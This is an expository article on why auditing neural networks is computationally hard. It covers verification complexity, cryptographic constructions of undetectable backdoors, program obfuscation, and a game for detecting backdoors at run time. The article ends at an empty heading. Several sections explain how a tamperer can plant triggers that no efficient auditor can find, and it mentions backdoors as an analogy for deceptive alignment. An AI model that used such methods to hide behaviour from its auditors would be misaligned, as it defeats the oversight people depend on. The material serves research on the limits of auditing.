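# Computational hardness limits on interpretability and auditing of neural networks

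## What it means to say that reading a network is computationally hard

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to improve the network's performance on example data. No programmer decides what a particular weight is for, so even the people who built a network cannot look up how it reaches its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the weights and from the signals inside the network as it runs. Auditors use these findings, alongside ordinary testing, to judge whether a model is fit for use.

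Computational complexity theory studies how many steps it takes to solve a problem. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied it to neural networks and proved that, for several questions an auditor would want to answer, no efficient method exists, given assumptions that most computer scientists accept. Some of the theorems concern networks that someone has deliberately tampered with, and others concern the search for the smallest part of a network that accounts for an output. People disagree about how far these results limit what we can learn about ordinarily trained networks, and much of the disagreement is over what "hard" means in a given theorem.

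### What an auditor wants to know

Auditors look inside a model to find faults, explain its decisions to the people they affect, and help developers repair it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, describe the aims more abstractly as a short description or explanation of what the network does, and precise prediction or control of it. To apply complexity theory, we must first turn such an aim into a question with a definite answer, such as whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output, which neurons are enough on their own to produce a particular answer, or whether the supplier altered the network before delivering it.

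How well an auditor can answer questions about a network depends partly on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole system, including its architecture, weights, activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients, and can train the model further. Grey-box access is in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the model's history, such as its training data, source code and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argue for fuller access, partly because there are far too many possible inputs to test and black-box methods are unreliable at finding rare failures.

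The hardness theorems concern a different shortage. An auditor with white-box access to a network already holds everything that determines its behaviour. If the inputs are strings of bits, running the network on every one of them would settle any question about what it does. What the auditor lacks is time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, build this into their definitions: their white-box detector receives a complete description of the model, and the only restriction on it is that it must run efficiently. (A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs, the triggers, while it behaves normally elsewhere.)

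It also matters when the auditor looks. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, distinguishes static detection from run-time detection. Static detection means deciding from the model alone, before use, whether it hides a bad behaviour. Run-time detection means deciding, during use, whether a given input is setting off a hidden behaviour. At run time the auditor doesn't have to search for the trigger, because any trigger is already in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that run-time detection is enough where an attacker had only one opportunity to modify the model.

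### A formula inside a network

A method is efficient, in the technical sense used here, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. For an input of size 300, a method that takes n² steps needs 90,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The standard example of a problem that seems to need the larger kind of number is satisfiability. Take a formula built from true-or-false variables:

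(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

The question is whether some choice of values for the variables makes the whole formula true. Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in it is a literal, which is either a variable or its negation.

A very small neural network can compute this formula. It needs only the ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not x₁" becomes 1 − x₁. Then give each clause the value 1 − ReLU(1 − number of true literals). With no true literal this is 1 − 1 = 0. With one or more, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause gets the value 1. The complete network is:

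c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₃) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

output = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1)

The output is 1 if both clauses hold and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1), both clause values are 1, so the output is 1. Changing x₃ to 0 makes c₂ 0, so the output becomes 0 too. Even though every weight is visible, deciding whether any input makes the output 1 is exactly the satisfiability problem for the formula.

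The example has only eight possible inputs, so one can try them all, and four satisfy the formula. The same construction works for m clauses, with the output ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)). A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network with 1,201 ReLUs, which is tiny by present standards, but trying every input would take 2³⁰⁰ runs. A well-known method is fast when each clause has two literals, as in the example, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula with three literals per clause.

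In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this same clause construction, with three literals, to argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a large and much-studied family. Verification here means deciding whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others. Their proof had gaps, one of which arose because network inputs are real numbers. They added a component meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but it also allows the value one half. If all the inputs are one half, every three-literal clause outputs 1, whether or not the formula has a solution. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this part of the argument and another, and confirmed the theorem. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single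 output.

Problems other than satisfiability also make networks hard to read. Any Boolean circuit, meaning a computation built from logic gates, has an equivalent neural network, so questions that are hard to answer about what circuits compute are also hard to answer about networks. Goldwasser and colleagues give a proof that a circuit whose gates each take a bounded number of inputs can be converted into a network of the same depth.

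### Degrees of hardness

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes according to the kind of work they take. The three-variable network above can illustrate most of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An efficient method finds the answer | What is the output on the input (1, 0, 1)? |
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof that one can check efficiently | Does any input make the output 1? (The proof is such an input.) |
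| coNP | A "no" has a short proof of that kind | At the input (1, 1, 1), do x₁ and x₃ fix the output whatever x₂ is? (A value of x₂ that changes the output proves "no".) |
| Σ2p | Some choice exists that works against every possible response | At (1, 1, 1), is there any set of two inputs that fixes the output? |
| #P | The answer is a count of solutions | How many inputs make the output 1? |
| Fixed-parameter tractable | The steep cost depends only on some quantity k, which may be small | Verifying a network with k ReLUs takes at most about 2ᵏ easy sub-problems |
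| Inapproximable | No efficient method can guarantee even a nearly best answer | Finding a subcircuit at most ten neurons larger than the smallest that works |

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, a process called reduction. It is complete for the class if it also belongs there. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for everything in NP, and decades of failed attempts on thousands of such problems are a major reason researchers doubt one exists. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that the general versions of the coNP, Σ2p and #P questions in the table are complete for those classes when the model is a ReLU network. These questions are explanation queries, which ask precisely why a model gave an output. The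 levels matter in practice because good software exists for many NP-complete problems, whereas a Σ2p-complete question requires a coNP check for each guess.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs because each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can handle it in polynomial time. With 10 ReLUs there are 1,024 cases to try, even if the network has thousands of inputs. Some problems are W[1]-hard for a given parameter, which is evidence that they are not fixed-parameter tractable, roughly as NP-hardness is evidence that a problem is not in P. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many questions about finding subcircuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a behaviour, also remain hard under several standard forms of approximation.

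Almost all of these results are conditional on P differing from NP, or on a stronger assumption, and nobody has proved even the weaker one. The question was still open at the start of December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, mentions announced proofs for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but none for P versus NP.

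### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P differs from NP, no efficient method answers the question correctly for every network, but a method may still do well on many. The paper in which Katz and colleagues prove hardness also presents Reluplex, a verification tool they applied to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on the state of every ReLU could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ sub-problems per network. But Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search, and it proved several safety properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

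Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that no efficient method succeeds, except rarely, on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs this version because people generate keys at random. If a problem has a few hard instances among many easy ones, it is hard in the worst case, but most random keys based on it would be easy to break. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even, so cryptographers who rely on factoring use the product of two large random primes instead.

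Most of cryptography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random instances. If P equalled NP, no such functions would exist. They might not exist even if P differs from NP, so cryptography has to assume more than that P and NP differ. For some problems, however, mathematicians have proved that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. One white-box backdoor construction by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on the worst-case hardness of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), because anyone who could solve the relevant random instances could also solve the hardest lattice instances. Their other white-box construction assumes the average-case hardness of finding a fully connected group of nodes that someone has hidden in a random network of links.

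How hard a network is to audit depends heavily on where it came from. An attacker can draw the network from a distribution that cryptographers believe to be hard. Ordinary training draws from some other distribution, and nobody has a usable mathematical description of it.

### Telling two networks apart

Proving that an alteration is undetectable requires a measure of detection. Suppose A is a network drawn at random from the output of an honest training procedure, and B is one drawn from the output of a tampering procedure. A detector D examines a network and returns 1 if it judges the network altered, 0 if not. Its advantage is

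|Pr[D(A) = 1] − Pr[D(B) = 1]|

where the probability covers the random choices in making the network and any that D makes itself. A detector that ignores the network and flips a coin returns 1 half the time in both cases, for an advantage of 0. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1. If an auditor faces A or B with equal chances and makes the best use of D, the auditor is right with probability one half plus half the advantage, so an advantage of 0.02 means being right 51 per cent of the time.

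Two distributions A and B are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the secret key) grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over every other fixed power of n. A and B are statistically indistinguishable if the advantage is negligible for every detector, including one with unlimited computing power, which means the two distributions are nearly the same.

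The gap between these definitions can be enormous. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string. One that turns 300 bits into 600 can produce at most 2³⁰⁰ of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always tell the generator's output from a truly random string. If the generator is secure, an efficient observer does hardly better than chance. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a similar geometric pair, in which one object is a featureless fuzzy ball of points in many dimensions and the other looks just like it except for stripes visible from a single direction.

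Detecting a backdoor at run time can also be possible with unlimited computing power but infeasible for any efficient method. Christiano and colleagues study a game in which a defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The attacker must make the alteration work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if the two functions disagree rarely enough, and the disagreement must be rarer when the functions come from a richer class. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change the function only at the trigger, and no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

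## The case from undetectable backdoors

A bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The network does well on all the bank's tests, but it also approves any application altered slightly in a secret way, and the company sells the alteration to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues open with an example like this, then prove that for some kinds of network the bank could not discover the fraud even by examining every weight.

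Such a proof carries more weight than a failed search. Before 2022, researchers had proposed many ways to plant backdoors and many ways to find them, and new methods on each side kept defeating earlier ones on the other. For the networks it covers, a theorem applies to every efficient procedure, including interpretability methods that nobody has invented yet. The hardness is average-case, so the result does not depend on a few unusual cases.

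### Undetectable compared with what

The definition starts from an ordinary training procedure, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two more efficient algorithms. One is a rival training procedure that takes the same data and returns a classifier h together with a secret key. The other takes the key and an input x, and returns an altered input x′ such that

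‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the alteration and γ is a fixed limit on it. Anyone with the key can therefore reverse the network's answer by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data, the classifiers from the two training procedures are computationally indistinguishable. It is white-box or black-box undetectable depending on the detectors' access to the classifier.

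A tampered network must be about as accurate as an honest one, or the auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must therefore be very rare in ordinary data. The definition also covers only whether the network came from Train or from its rival. If Train itself often produces networks that treat some group of applicants unfairly, an auditor may be able to see the unfairness in the weights and still not know whether anyone tampered with the network.

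### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

In a digital signature scheme, a user signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. No efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key, even given many signed messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove under that assumption alone that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The triggers are inputs that contain a valid signature. To find an input on which the tampered and original networks disagree, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which the assumption rules out. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one.

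Part of this guarantee holds even with white-box access, because someone who reads the weights still cannot efficiently find a trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, and a careful reader might recognise it. The auditor would then know that the network had a backdoor, even without being able to activate it, which is usually enough reason to reject the network. On its own, the signature theorem is therefore a good argument for the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend. Hiding the signature check as well calls for program obfuscation.

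### Backdoors that reading cannot reveal

The white-box theorems of 2022 concern networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the training procedure picks at random and never adjusts. In Random Fourier Features, a method Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, each hidden unit applies a cosine to a randomly weighted sum of the inputs, and training sets only the weights that combine the hidden units' outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, this method has a white-box undetectable backdoor for any training data. The tamperer follows the prescribed training procedure and manipulates only the random numbers it uses. An auditor cannot detect the backdoor even with access to the architecture, the weights, the training data and those random numbers.

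The proof goes through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a relative of the Learning With Errors problem (LWE) on which much recent cryptography depends. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many sums. Each sum is a known combination of the secret numbers plus a small random error, and the publisher gives only its remainder after division by a fixed number. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. With them, nobody knows an efficient method. CLWE uses real numbers instead. Each sample is a random point y in many dimensions, together with a number

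z = r⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, ⟨y, s⟩ measures how far y lies along it, r is a scale factor, e is a small error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which z has nothing to do with y. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues state their assumption in those terms. One lattice problem asks roughly how long the shortest vector is, another asks for a full set of short vectors pointing in independent directions, and at least one of them must be hard for quantum computers.

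A detector could be used to solve CLWE, the problem of telling whether a batch of random numbers has a secret direction hidden in it. Running the training procedure on the batch produces a tampered network if it does and an ordinary network if it doesn't, so a detector that could tell the networks apart would also tell the batches apart. Solving CLWE would in turn solve the lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that earlier detection methods that search for unusual directions in a network's statistics could therefore succeed here only by solving lattice problems.

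The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and it guarantees little security for a very small trigger in a network of fixed size. In a network with d inputs, the key holder needs to change only about d^(1/c) of them, where c can be any fixed whole number. The lattice problem in the proof has the same number of dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and c = 4, that number is ten, and ten-dimensional lattice problems are easy to solve. With c = 2, it is 100. This backdoor is also replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can reuse the alteration on other inputs.

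Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, which classify an input by comparing the average of the hidden units with a threshold. The result assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. In sparse PCA, the data are random points that vary equally in all directions except one, along which they vary somewhat more, and that direction involves only a few coordinates. For suitable parameters, distinguishing these data from data with no such direction is hard if detecting a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph, is hard.

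In a graph of a million nodes where a coin toss decides each link, the largest clique (a group whose members are all linked to each other) that arises by chance has a few dozen members. Anyone who could check every group would notice a planted clique of 100, but no known efficient method finds planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, here 1,000. The reduction works as before, by turning a detector for tampered neural networks into a detector for planted cliques. The result is more limited than the one for Random Fourier Features because the backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes", the training procedure is very simple, and part of the argument is only sketched.

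These theorems also limit what an auditor can certify. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, and a robust network is one that has none. If a training procedure always produces robust networks but has an undetectable backdoor, the tampered networks have an adversarial example near every input. No efficient test can pass the robust networks and fail the tampered ones, because such a test would detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this holds for any future robust training method, as long as it has an undetectable backdoor.

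### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor might still give its owner very little, because ordinary networks already have many adversarial examples and anyone with the weights can search for them. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoors are different because using them requires a secret key and much smaller changes to the input than those that usually fool a network.

That argument has not held up for the CLWE backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an efficient attacker can do without the key. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder an advantage over every such attacker. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that the CLWE backdoor has a strength below one, so an attacker with no key can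 do at least as well as the person who planted it. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds.

### Tampering that leaves almost no trace

The main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, gives a backdoor of provable strength. The theorem also applies to deep networks, and almost all of the backdoor's undetectability holds against auditors with unlimited computing power.

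The networks are feedforward, so signals pass through the layers in one direction, and they must meet three constraints. First, the opening layer compresses the n inputs by multiplying them by a frozen m-by-n matrix of random Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n. Second, the remaining layers can train freely but must together be bi-Lipschitz, which means they can stretch or shrink the distance between two signals only by bounded factors. The distortion β is the ratio of the most these layers stretch any distance to the least they stretch one. Third, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. Bogdanov and colleagues defend the constraints as reasonable. Random compression is a common way to save parameters because it roughly preserves distances between data points, and other researchers have deliberately limited how far layers can stretch distances to make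 networks more robust.

In the 2022 constructions, a small change to the input makes a large difference to the output. Here it is the other way round. Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a network M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

so that a small δ means the network treats two distinct inputs as almost the same. An attacker could use such pairs to slip something past a system that ought to flag it. The key gives a colliding partner for every input, and the strength of the backdoor is the smallest δ that an efficient searcher can reach without the key, divided by the largest δ that the key holder ever has to accept.

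Bogdanov and colleagues prove that every efficient training procedure that meets the constraints has a backdoored version with, up to logarithmic factors,

total variation distance ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

Total variation distance measures how far apart the honest and tampered distributions are across all the weights, and it equals the largest advantage any detector can have.

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, then ignoring logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. An auditor with unlimited computing power, given an honest or a tampered network with equal probability, could correctly tell which it was at most about 55 per cent of the time. The strength is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ divided by β, because 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and √(nm) is 1,000.

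The key holder's partner input differs from the original by one unit in every coordinate, so the two are 100 apart. A first layer without the backdoor would typically put them about 1,000 apart, but the backdoored layer puts them within about 10⁻²⁷ of each other. Under the lattice assumption, an efficient searcher without the key cannot find any pair that ends up much less than 1 apart after the first layer.

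The guaranteed strength of the backdoor falls quickly as the network gets deeper. The networks use the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, commonly by a factor of 100. In the bound, every layer can contribute that factor to β. If the weight matrices add no distortion, a network of ten layers has a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷. At fourteen layers the guarantee drops below one, although the backdoor may well be stronger than the bound.

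The first half of the proof, which needs no cryptographic assumption, shows that planting an extreme colliding pair of inputs hardly changes the distribution of networks, because an honest network of this kind almost always contains such pairs too. The tamperer's advantage is knowing where one of them is. The second half assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard and shows that outsiders cannot efficiently find any such pair. The later layers keep distant signals apart, so a collision in the output must already exist after the first layer. The difference between the two inputs is then a vector of small integers that the random matrix maps to nearly zero, and an efficient way to find such vectors would solve those lattice problems.

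The usual definition of "statistically undetectable" requires a negligible advantage. The term is looser here, because √(m/n) shrinks slowly. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size, so their bound is close to the best possible. The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights. In the example above, the total averages 1,000,000 for untampered networks and about 999,900 for tampered ones, but it typically varies by some 1,400 from one network to the next. An auditor who used the test on a single network would be right about 51.4 per cent of the time. With a thousand networks from one supplier, either all untampered or each tampered with independently, the auditor would be right about 87 per cent of the time. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker for a supplier who tampers with every customer's network than for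 one who tampers with a single network.

In small accompanying experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent at most for purely linear models, so a network can still learn something useful under the constraints. At that size, though, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before dividing by β, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these experiments.

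In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted solution came 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three search algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues made these planted solutions so extreme that the statistical guarantee no longer holds. They think it plausible that only inefficient tests could detect them, but have not proved it.

### Testing the assumptions against the news of 2026

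A theorem that assumes a problem is hard guarantees nothing if the problem turns out to be easy. In their July paper, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had broken no standardised cryptographic building block and that nobody expected them to. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.

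Those standards are relevant here because several of them also depend on lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, which have a repeating algebraic structure that makes them more efficient. The backdoor theorems assume only that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard. An efficient method for solving those problems would also work on module lattices, but a method that exploits the structure of module lattices might not work on others. The theorems therefore make a weaker, and so safer, assumption than the standards do.

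That difference mattered in November, when Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of LWE. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so the attack has no practical use at present, though improvements are likely. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for them. On this evidence, the assumption behind the lattice-based backdoors is slightly better supported than before. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are unrelated to this lattice work.

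Two other claims bear on the same assumption. In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft with a supposed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a quantum computing problem closely tied to lattices. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox) explains that a correct algorithm would have broken some post-quantum cryptography, but others have since refuted the draft. In October, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponentially many steps. CIRG notes that this has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These attacks are still far from polynomial time, and only a polynomial-time attack on arbitrary lattices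 would undo the theorems for Random Fourier Features and for deep networks.

If such an attack appeared, the two theorems would fail in different ways. The 2022 proof would no longer show that the tampering is undetectable. The 2026 tampering would remain just as hard to detect, because that half of the proof needs no hardness assumption. But outsiders might be able to find colliding pairs without the key, which could make the key worthless. The ReLU theorem would be unaffected because it depends on the hardness of finding planted cliques. Goldwasser and colleagues called that hardness widely believed in 2022, but it lacks the worst-case backing that lattice problems have. The signature theorem is the safest, since it requires only that some one-way function exists.

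### Which networks the theorems cover

The white-box theorems all concern networks whose first layer is set at random and never trained. In normal practice, gradient descent adjusts every layer from its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could last through further training. None of these results applies to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained in the usual way.

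The 2026 theorem covers deeper networks but excludes many common designs. The standard ReLU violates the second constraint because it sends all negative numbers to zero. Any later layer that compresses its input also violates it, which rules out most classifiers with only a few possible answers. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore built their demonstration around a network that outputs long lists of numbers instead of labels. Other researchers have recently extended undetectable backdoors to more practical image classifiers, but they rely on different assumptions, and their evidence that nobody can detect the backdoors is computational or purely empirical.

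The theorems also require a tamperer who chooses the random numbers dishonestly and keeps the key, so a customer who could supply those numbers, or check where they came from, would block these particular attacks. The theorems do not establish what a developer with no such intent is likely to produce, except that honest networks in the 2026 class contain colliding pairs of their own. The result is close to as strong as it could be for an auditor who buys a network of the kind the theorems cover from a supplier with something to hide. If the assumptions hold, no amount of skill at reading weights will help that auditor. The proofs do not address how far the same difficulty extends to networks with learned layers and no hidden key.

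## The case from program obfuscation

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can be exposed if someone reading the network recognises the part that checks signatures. An obfuscator could hide that part. It rewrites a program so that nobody can understand the code but the program still computes the same function. Software makers have scrambled their code informally for decades, and other people regularly unscramble it, as the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin recounts in *Obfuscation* (2026). Cryptographers want a method with a proof of security. A method that worked on arbitrary programs would also work on neural networks, and the hardness results would no longer depend on frozen random layers.

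### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

The most ambitious goal of obfuscation is a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from the rewritten program's code, they could also efficiently work out by running it on inputs of their choice. White-box access would then give an auditor no advantage over black-box access.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can ensure, for every program, that having the code reveals no more than running it. Their argument uses two programs that contain the same two long random strings, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as its input, runs that code on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has obfuscated versions of both can run D on C's code and get a 1, however unreadable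 the code is. Someone who can only run the two programs will almost certainly never find α, and so cannot tell C from a program that always returns zeros.

The full proof merges C and D into a single program. It applies even to an obfuscator that has unlimited time and needs to hide only one bit of information. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. It proves that reading the code of some programs reveals more than testing them does, which is much less than an auditor would need to find a backdoor. They also note that weaker kinds of obfuscation might still be possible.

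### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers went on to pursue a weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient procedure that rewrites Boolean circuits without changing what they compute. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient reader can tell a rewritten version of one from a rewritten version of the other. For example, "x and (y or z)" always gives the same output as "(x and y) or (x and z)". If we pad the shorter formula to the length of the longer one and obfuscate one of the two, an efficient reader cannot tell which formula we started from.

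This definition does not require the result to be hard to understand. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all circuits of the given size and output the alphabetically first one that computes the right function, a method that *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) traces to Barak and colleagues. The obfuscator would then give identical outputs for equivalent circuits. Those outputs might be quite readable, but they would keep no trace of how somebody wrote the original. The difficulty is doing this efficiently.

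For years, every proposed method relied on assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that uses only assumptions with a longer history. There are four:

- Learning With Errors is hard.
- A related problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. Here most of the published sums are exact and a few are completely random.
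- A pseudorandom generator exists in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- A standard problem about algebraic groups, which cryptographers have used since 2005, is hard.

Each must hold even against attackers who can take 2^(λ^c) steps, where λ is the security parameter and c is some constant above zero.

Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the obfuscation constructions from well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the most pressing open question in the field is whether any obfuscation can resist quantum attack. They add that all the lattice-based candidates use non-standard assumptions, many of which have already failed. Results that depend on obfuscation therefore have weaker support than the lattice-based backdoors.

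Obfuscation is also extremely slow. Buterin puts the running time of the best-supported methods somewhere above λ¹⁰, which is at least 10²⁰ because λ is usually 100 or 120. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he estimates that an actual run would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) speed up one step by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, using newer and less tested assumptions. A different step now takes up most of the running time, and they still call obfuscation far from practical. The 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make obfuscation usable, includes the goal of handling programs with at least 64 bits of input, while a single small image from Fashion-MNIST has 6,272 bits.

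Nobody is about to obfuscate a commercial network in this way, but the theorems matter because they rule out a detection method that works on every network. Boolean circuits and neural networks can be converted into each other, so an obfuscator for circuits also gives one for networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable even with white-box access, provided that honest suppliers also obfuscate their finished networks.

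### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this kind of run-time detection as a game about a class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. The class could be all decision trees of a certain size, for instance, or all networks of a certain shape. The game goes as follows:

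1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on a random input the chance that they disagree can be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger.
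5. The defender accepts or rejects, after studying the full description of the function and as many random inputs as time allows.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender that simply guesses wins half the time.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise there is no basis for calling one function the original and the other backdoored. If f and f* disagree on a handful of inputs, either function can be described as an altered version of the other. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick any two functions that rarely disagree and use any input on which they differ as the trigger.

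It also matters that the attacker chooses f before x* is drawn. Consider the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would have a function that returns 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so even unlimited computing power would not help it tell the two cases apart. Under the actual rules, f is already fixed when x* is drawn, so f almost certainly returns 0 at x*, and f* must then return 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input it is given.

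### Defence with unlimited computing power

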